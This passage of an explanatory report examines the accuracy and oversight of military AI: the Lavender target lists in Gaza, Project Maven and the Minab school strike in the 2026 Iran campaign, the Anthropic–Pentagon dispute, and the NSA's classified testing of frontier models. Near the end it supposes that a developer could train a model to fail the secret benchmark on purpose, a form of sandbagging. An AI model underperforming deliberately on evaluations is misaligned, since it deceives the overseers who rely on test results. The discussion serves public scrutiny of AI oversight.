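At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, though the number rose and fell as officers moved the threshold. Before the war, the army had mostly reserved this kind of individual targeting for senior commanders and had spent much longer on each one. Now it also wanted to target junior members, most of whom it had never routinely tracked.

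The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the program had chosen someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check would catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or policeman. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks.

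The known mistakes were often of that second kind. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A source who had worked with the army's data scientists told Abraham that the training data counted civil defence workers as militants. A program trained on this data would probably mark more civil defence workers, and a reviewer who used the same loose definition of a militant would call the result correct.

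### What a sample of several hundred can show

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets. They concluded that the system was right about a person's membership 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its wide use, according to +972 Magazine.

If the officers described this check accurately, it was in one respect better than the NSA's test of SKYNET, because the checkers sampled people whom the program had already marked and counted how many it had marked correctly. The NSA's analysts are not known to have done this. The sample was also large enough to give a useful estimate: if the staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share marked correctly runs from about 86 to 93 percent. An error rate of 10 percent is also more plausible for Lavender than for SKYNET,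 because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants and Pakistan had few couriers.

The sample could not show whether the checkers were right. They belonged to the same intelligence organization and presumably worked from its files, perhaps including the surveillance data that Lavender had used. They could not ask the people on the list, and nobody outside the organization could challenge a label. If they confirmed every real militant but also accepted half of the program's mistakes, a result of 90 percent would mean that only 80 percent of those marked were militants. They could also have rejected real militants for lack of proof, which would make the program look less accurate than it was.

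The result from a sample also applies only to the list the sample was drawn from. If officers later lowered the threshold, they added people the program was less certain about, and the earlier result did not apply to them. The table shows how many people on a list of 37,000 would be there by mistake under different assumptions. The last two rows use invented numbers.

| Assumption | People wrongly marked |
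|---|---|
| The sample's 90 percent is exactly right | 3,700 |
| The sample had 300 people, allowing for chance | About 2,600 to 5,100 |
| The checkers accepted half of the program's mistakes | 7,400 |
| 90 percent is right for the first 20,000 people, but only 70 percent for the 17,000 added later | 7,100 |

The sample also didn't measure how many militants the program missed, or account for the other people in a building when a bomb hit it. The officers told Abraham that the army often struck men at home, at night, and that in the early weeks it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Under that policy, many civilians would have died even if the classifier had been perfect.

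The army's most important decision may have been how to use the result. An average accuracy of 90 percent can justify using a program to suggest whom analysts should investigate next, but according to the officers, the army took it as a reason to investigate less. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the army's AI tools have been more about speed than accuracy. One intelligence officer, quoted by Ynet, said of commanders, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets".

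### The army's account

The army rejected the article when it came out, saying in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". According to the AI Incident Database, the army had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier one described a different system, Habsora, which suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets.

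The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) gave a fuller account in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. They describe Lavender as a database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They say that an analyst must examine each person independently, a second intelligence officer must approve the target, and inclusion in the database can never be the only basis for a strike. They also say the data is regularly updated and verified. They do not mention a score or the sample check, and they give no error rate.

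Many of these denials and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because the denials concern what the rules require and the officers described what people did. A rule that an analyst must examine each target independently does not set a minimum time, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name can still record that a human approved it.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's abbreviation for collateral damage. It features 24 people presented as soldiers from Unit 8200, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The army denied their claim that it had approved a strike expected to kill as many as 500 civilians, and objected that nobody could verify who the speakers were. The film adds witnesses to the 2024 article but is not independent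 of it, because Abraham made both and outsiders cannot tell whether some of the same people appear in each.

A military official who had not seen the whole film told i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) that targeting has seven stages, and that the interviewees had worked only in the first, intelligence analysis. The official said that a separate officer verifies the intelligence in the second stage, and that the later stages are planning, legal review, the commander's decision, a last check before the strike and a review afterwards.

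This objection is reasonable for the interviewees' claims about final decisions on strikes, since planners could have chosen a smaller bomb or cancelled the attack. It is less convincing for their claims about Lavender, because whether a man belongs to Hamas is mostly decided in the first two stages, and a lawyer who reviews the plan later normally has to rely on what intelligence officers have written about him. People who worked in the first stage were well placed to know how carefully analysts checked the program's output, though they may not have known how carefully the second officer did.

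Outside critics have had no access to Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it could not measure their error rates. No official body that has seen Lavender's records has published a finding on its accuracy. The army's inquiries into 7 October examined the failure to stop the attack, not how the army chose targets afterwards.

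The people who spoke to Abraham took a considerable risk. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *'Blood libel': IDF chief orders legal review, classified leak probe* that Zamir ordered a legal review and an investigation into possible leaks of classified material. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* reports that the culture minister accused the filmmakers of treason and that crowds gathered outside the Szor family's home. The army says that soldiers who witness a violation of the law must report it through official channels. But a soldier who thinks 20 seconds is too short may be objecting to a policy that commanders approved, and reports made through those channels go back to the commanders.

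### Doubting an analyst and trusting a program

The army seems to have demanded too much proof for W.'s warning and too little for Lavender's judgments. An officer dismissed the warning although W. had a captured plan and matching exercises to support it. A few weeks later, if the officers' accounts are right, the army accepted thousands of the program's judgments on the basis of one sample.

There is some evidence that a preference for technology contributed, including Numa's remark about speech-to-text software and the finding about overreliance on surveillance. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024), which summarizes an investigation by the *Washington Post*, reports that the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning", in which even low-level analysts could easily brief top commanders. The investigation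 also described a debate among senior officers about whether AI recommendations got enough scrutiny. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the army replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate.

But the army did not trust machines consistently. On the night before the attack, its surveillance systems detected Hamas members activating dozens of Israeli SIM cards, and officers discounted that too, because Hamas had done the same before without attacking. W. worked for a unit that depends on electronic interception. The division doubted her conclusion, and no evidence suggests it would have believed a computer that reached the same one.

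The circumstances were also different. W. was predicting a single event without a close precedent, while Lavender sorted people into a category with thousands of known examples. As far as anyone knows, the officer who dismissed her was not one of those who approved Lavender. The attack also changed which mistakes commanders feared. Before it, a false alarm meant cancelled leave and tired troops. Afterwards, many commanders probably thought that missing a militant was worse than wrongly marking someone as one.

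A simpler explanation that fits both cases is that the army accepted the answer that suited what its commanders already believed or needed. Before the attack, that answer was that Hamas was deterred, and afterwards it was that there were thousands more targets to strike. This would also explain why officers discounted the SIM cards. The army's own findings support this explanation for the warnings. For Lavender, the evidence comes mainly from anonymous officers who spoke to one journalist. The army could test their account against records it has not published, such as the results of the sample check and the time reviewers spent on each name.

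## The Pentagon's targeting AI, from Project Maven to the 2026 Iran campaign

Outsiders know Lavender's accuracy only from a few anonymous officers. They know somewhat more about Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, because people involved have given reporters several accuracy figures since it began in 2017. Most of these figures show poor accuracy, but they are years old. No comparable figures are public for the much larger system that helped the US military attack thousands of targets in Iran in 2026.

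### From drone video to a map of targets

Maven's first job was to search drone video for people and vehicles. The US military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes one case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Officials said at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson interviewed many of the programme's staff for her book *Project Maven* and found that its founders had targeting in mind from the start.

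The team first tried the software in Somalia in 2017, partly because a failure there would attract little attention. The software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, it also labelled clouds as flying school buses. The analysts soon stopped using it. The team then sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and adjust how the detections appeared on screen. Even some of Maven's supporters doubted it would ever work until it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. But in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says it was "extremely shonky for years after that".

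Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, had served in Afghanistan, where homemade bombs were killing Americans and he could not get reliable records of earlier attacks. He ran the programme as though he were still at war. By Manson's account, he told his staff not to break the law but did not much mind if they broke policy. The Marine Corps later reprimanded him for overseeing a toxic culture.

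Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which built what became the Maven Smart System. All the US military's combatant commands, which run its operations around the world, now have it. It works roughly like this:

1. Computer-vision programs mark objects in drone and satellite images.
2. The system puts these on a digital map with intercepted signals and other intelligence. One public count put the number of data feeds at 179.
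3. It works out which aircraft, with which weapons, could attack a chosen target.
4. A person approves the strike.

The Pentagon later added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to speed up the work between these steps. Military leaders often promise there will always be a "human in the loop", but the department's policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Maven's developers told Manson in 2023 and 2024 that people had been involved at six points in the decision process. They said computers were replacing people at three of those points, and the person at a fourth was becoming a supervisor.

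### What the accuracy figures measured

Maven's budget is classified, and Lawfare reports that the programme has been exempt from Freedom of Information requests for years. The most useful public figures come from The Economist's review and from *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which repeats numbers that Bloomberg published in 2024.

| Setting | Reported result |
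|---|---|
| Afghanistan, against dusty yellow ground | About 70% success |
| The Philippines, against green jungle | About 30% success |
| Comparison with human analysts, published in 2024 | Maven about 60%, analysts 84% |
| The same comparison, in bad conditions | Maven below 30% |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's deployment there | Ten false detections per square kilometre |

The Pentagon's own testing guidebook would predict the drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines. In Ukraine, the software also performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The team gathered new images, retrained its programs, sometimes overnight, and cut the number of programs from more than 1,500 to about two dozen.

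As with SKYNET, a success rate means little without the number of false detections. Suppose Maven searched 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks. If it found 60 percent of the tanks and made ten false detections per square kilometre, it would mark 30 tanks and 1,000 other things, so only about 3 percent of its detections would be right. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different settings. Analysts would also discard many of the false detections, but that takes longer when the program marks more things.

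Speed can also protect people. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When Maven's staff ran the software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is a single video, chosen for what it contained, but it shows why officers who knew about Maven's errors still wanted the software.

### An Air Force program that was confidently wrong

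Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes a separate Air Force experiment that revealed a more dangerous problem, overconfidence. A program had learned to recognize a single surface-to-surface missile from a sensor at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right only about 25 percent of the time, although it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

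The 90 percent was therefore the program's estimate of its own accuracy, not a result from an earlier test. Recognition programs usually attach such a confidence score to each answer. Testers can check the scores by collecting answers scored at about 90 percent and counting how many are right. If Simpson's figures applied to 100 detections, an operator who trusted the scores would expect ten mistakes and get 75. Showing the operator a confidence score would have made things worse, because the score came from the same poor training as the answers.

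The Air Force discovered this because its testers knew where the missiles were. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Armed forces often have many images of a target from one angle and few from others, and they cannot easily photograph more Russian or Chinese missiles. Sometimes they also throw useful data away. When Maven's staff wanted to train a program to find submarines, they learned that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission.

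These figures are for old software, and image recognition has improved greatly since. A more recent Air Force exercise tested AI on planning attacks instead. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI programs produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the AI plans would not have worked.

### The Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the total reached 13,000 within a month. The longer period is more plausible, because in an interview published on 27 March Manson gave Central Command's latest count as 7,800 targets.

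Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that processes that had taken hours or days sometimes took seconds. He did not name the tools. Manson identified them as the Maven Smart System and Claude, Anthropic's language model. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank the first day's targets. Manson describes a smaller role for Claude, which sped up the steps after computer vision had found objects in images.

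She also points out that the military could have hit 1,000 targets in a day without AI. Planners prepare many targets years before a war, so the total does not show how many came from Maven or how long anyone spent checking them. The total also does not measure accuracy. Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

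### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its compound. Amnesty International, cited by Air Force Times, found from satellite images that a wall separated the two by 2016.

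The Pentagon opened an inquiry but had not released its findings by 26 November, so what the public knows of them comes from officials speaking to reporters. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Later reports described two missed chances to correct the data:

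- Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note. The people preparing the strike missed it, partly because their computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes.
- The platform for preparing targets displayed alerts to check old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

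Accounts of the AI's role in the strike differ. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the inquiry who said that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) summarized that report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only one of those causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his own opinion that a human made the final call, not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

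All of this could be true at once. If the intelligence file still described the site as part of a base, Maven could have recommended it because of that description, and an officer reading the same file would have had little reason to object. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike after two earlier American mistakes in Afghanistan, an attack on a medical facility in 2015 and a drone strike on a family in 2021. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies such failures even when it does not create them. A system that selects targets faster will reach those with faulty files sooner, and reviewers will have less time to check each one.

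An ordinary accuracy test might not have caught the mistake, because if testers had used the Defense Intelligence Agency's records as ground truth, they would have scored a recommendation to attack the school as correct. They needed a recent satellite image or the school's website to find the mistake. Outsiders can't correct a secret target list, and there is a good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would warn the enemy. But staff with clearances could have compared the list with public information about schools without revealing anything.

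Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An American official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the delay since then was because failures going back years needed further investigation. That may be true, but the delay has also kept Congress and the public from learning what went wrong while the war continues. Members of Congress asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and in July they demanded the findings, as reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", no matter who or what had made the decision.

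### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025, nine months before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. His memo reduced its authorized civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He said the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. By September, the number of posts had risen to 45.

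GAO examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which even staff with the right clearance need in order to read and discuss classified material. This made it harder to oversee work involving classified information.

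DOT&E's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) instead reports that 90 programmes were removed from a list of 173. GAO's summary gives 173 as the size of the 2025 list, which fits the first account better. Some programmes left for harmless reasons, such as having finished their tests. But the list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on a fast track for new equipment, and assessors worried that the armed forces could use that track to avoid legally required tests.

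Hegseth's reorganization also closed the DOT&E directorate that handled emerging technologies, although the office gained units for cyber and space. GAO identified a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it reported no confirmed case. Its findings cover weapons in general and do not establish that the cuts affected Maven.

A smaller office is supposed to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, the month the war began, it had filled only three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

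### Thirty days to adopt a model

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law requires them. The board cannot cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but much software testing is required only by the department's own policies.

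Until May, the Pentagon had approved only one supplier of frontier models for its most highly classified networks. It then raised the number to eight. If each supplier released four new models a year, testers would receive one about every 11 days and would usually have two or three in their 30-day window. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department has not expanded its testing staff or facilities to match. They call the removal of old barriers long overdue, but argue that a rushed evaluation defeats its purpose because operators will avoid a model whose faults nobody has identified. The analysts in Somalia avoided a model for this reason in 2017.

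The strategy also required the department to demonstrate its priority AI projects by July 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by August.

### A supplier that objected

Anthropic had been the only approved supplier. It had sought classified work early and openly, and its model, Claude, was helping the military choose what to bomb. But it wanted its contract to forbid using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that language models were not ready for such weapons and needed more testing.

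The Pentagon rejected these terms. It insisted that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes", as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Officials said that the department did not carry out mass domestic surveillance and already had a policy on autonomous weapons. They were reasonably concerned about control, since a commander who depends on a program in combat cannot let a company decide which lawful orders the program will support. Anthropic also had grounds for worry, because a model may not be reliable enough for a lawful task. According to Manson, the two sides came close to a deal, and the talks depended partly on the word "appropriate" in the department's policy on human judgment.

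When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the designation remained in force and that a federal appeals court in Washington would probably rule within a month or two. He also said that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier. Manson thinks the argument over principle is hard to separate from politics, since President Trump had called the company "left-wing nut jobs". Anthropic's objections were also narrow. It had applied unsuccessfully to join a Pentagon contest to build swarms of voice-controlled drones.

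A company has advantages that Roy Woodruff and Thomas Drake lacked. It can negotiate before it hands over its work, argue in public without revealing secrets, and pay lawyers for years. But it knows less than an employee about what happens afterwards. Manson found that outsiders could not see everything the military did with its tools on classified networks. Anthropic could object to what a contract would allow, but it would have had trouble discovering misuse or a pattern of errors in Maven. Seven other suppliers could replace it, so its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from developing autonomous weapons.

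Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because a supplier might also fall behind its competitors. He said people who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. User preference and speed are useful to know, but they don't measure how often the models make mistakes. Whatever the department had learned about Claude's mistakes in Maven would apply only partly to the models that replaced it.

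### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make frontier models available to national security staff without delay. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and demands "rigorous" testing of their security and functions. The published text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes these steps:

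- By early September, officials were to plan secure computing facilities and a range for testing national security AI, if Congress provided the money.
- By early October, the Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". White House officials would review them before any publication.
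- By the same date, agencies were to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks.
- Agencies were to ensure that no company could disable, restrict or secretly alter a system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They could grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing.

Standard methods would make it harder for each programme to choose flattering measures, and exchanges between networks might help testers now separated by security compartments. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for ensuring that AI is safe nor directs money to the work. The first objection is only partly right, since the memorandum does specify who must write the testing methods. But its public text does not give testers the power to stop a deployment, and it does not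 specify who scores the tests or who must see the results. A classified annex may cover some of this. Executive Order 14409 deals separately with the NSA's classified tests of frontier models.

### The case for speed

Hegseth summarized the department's argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Waiting also leads to deaths if troops must fight with worse tools, and China will not wait for American testers. Slow adoption is a problem. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. Maven's history supports learning by use, because its staff discovered the problems caused by snow and missing turrets only in Ukraine.

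Critics answer that the military can learn this way only if it records mistakes and tells the people who can correct them. Engineers in Ukraine retrained the programs within days, but in the Minab case an analyst's correction apparently sat unread for years. Hegseth's tradeoff also assumes that risks accepted during purchasing will not become risks in combat, an assumption independent testers are supposed to check. The department could support its case by publishing how often strikes hit the wrong target before and after it adopted Maven, with secret details removed.

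It may already have such figures. Manson says that the push for speed "comes with a requirement for testing", but that outsiders need examples of this testing. Classified evaluations could show that Maven now outperforms human analysts, or that it still fails in particular places and commanders have forbidden its use there. They would be most useful to the officers who approve strikes, but outsiders cannot tell whether those officers see them.

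## The NSA's classified tests of frontier models

The Pentagon keeps most test results secret for Maven, a system it uses itself. In June 2026 the US government decided to run secret tests, led by the NSA, on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The private companies that build these models also sell them to the public, and they may not learn exactly how the NSA judges their models.

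The NSA did not build these models, so it has less reason to overrate them than its analysts had when they scored SKYNET, their own classifier for identifying couriers. But the NSA is also a customer, since NSPM-11 orders agencies to give national security staff the best models without delay.

### The steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up this process:

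1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order does not list these capabilities, but finding and exploiting flaws in software is an obvious candidate.
2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
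4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The last step is useful because a model that finds flaws can help a bank or a power company repair them before criminals get a similar model.

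Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold.

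According to commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Trump had declined to sign an earlier version that was almost the same but allowed 90 days for the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that developers could decline to take part.

### Civilian testing before the order

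According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading companies joined them in 2026. The companies work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency for measurement standards.

Under the order, the agencies consult NIST when they design the benchmark, but NIST has no named role in deciding which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

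The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for civilian testing did not provide for public transparency either. But NIST and a company can agree to publish a method or a result, whereas only an authorized official can release a classified one. The earlier agreements also set no secret threshold for giving a model special status.

The best practical argument for having the NSA test models is that it has the specialists to do it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls this too small to assess models systematically. This is also a reason to give CAISI more money, though hiring and training specialists would take time that the government may not have had.

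### A seven-page secret

The White House announced that the framework had met its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Some companies already knew a good deal. According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits. The office reportedly briefed those three and Meta on 4 August, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks*.

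Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

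The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages. Almost everything was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

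In a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 relevant records and would withhold all of them. Its list, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes, has to identify each record without giving away its contents:

| Record | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
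| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Presidential communications, internal deliberations, legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The messages on this list begin on 25 June, so the government was approving partners for early access five weeks before it finished the framework. It based the partners' names on customer lists that the companies had supplied in confidence, which suggests that being an AI company's customer was one way to become a trusted partner. Protect Democracy had also asked what legal authority the framework rests on, and the only record the government listed in answer was the draft order from May.

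A court could still order the government to release some of this, though Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of early November. The NSA is not a defendant, and seven pages are unlikely to contain both the framework and the test tasks. So even if Protect Democracy wins, the public will probably learn the rules for taking part but not how the NSA scores a model.

### Models held back

The government began restricting models before the framework existed. In June it intervened against Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest public model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using it, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access because of security fears. The foundation adds that OpenAI appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's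 request. It concludes that the voluntary programme was in practice a system of compulsory approval. In August, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often disagrees with the foundation, reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The legal journal Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any real licensing system, because the administration could not impose one without authority from Congress. But that would protect only companies willing to sue. A developer that wants government contracts, or fears losing the ones it has, may prefer to wait a few weeks when officials ask. Anthropic has taken the government to court, but its dispute with the Pentagon has also shown other companies the consequences that refusing can have.

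*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December 2026, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name the models or say whether they had failed the classified benchmark or worried officials for some other reason. He did not identify his sources, but his account fits what happened in June. If he is right, companies have been treating the government's objections as decisions, although the order gives the government no power to approve or reject a model.

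According to the same article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI over the summer that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break codes. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

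VandeHei was unsure whether every company complied. A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography and give the agency a first look at any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

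Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct code-breaking research and who sees the results. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the anonymous sources said that foreign cryptographers at American companies might make a discovery and lose the right to read their own work once the government classified it.

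The confidential warnings had some success. The companies told the government about a serious problem, it stayed secret for months, and on 2 December the NSA and the companies warned the public that at least one important encryption protocol was weaker than experts had believed. VandeHei considered the cooperation smart, but by his account the companies reported their own discoveries. The episode therefore supports having an agency to which developers can safely report bad news. It is not evidence that the classified benchmark works, since nobody has said that the benchmark detected anything.

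### Reasons to keep the test secret

If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would stop measuring general ability. AI companies usually want high scores because they advertise them, but a high score on these tests can bring a month of government scrutiny, so a company in a hurry might want a low one. If it had the tasks, it could train a model to fail them without making it worse at similar problems.

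The tasks themselves could also be dangerous. A realistic test of hacking might use a flaw in software that hospitals or power stations still run. If the test were published, attackers would learn where to look from the task and which model to use from the results. The NSA may have to use such flaws because exercises with well-known answers test a model's memory as much as its skill.

Officials with clearances may also know about attacks that companies have never seen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers can lack the necessary data or expertise.

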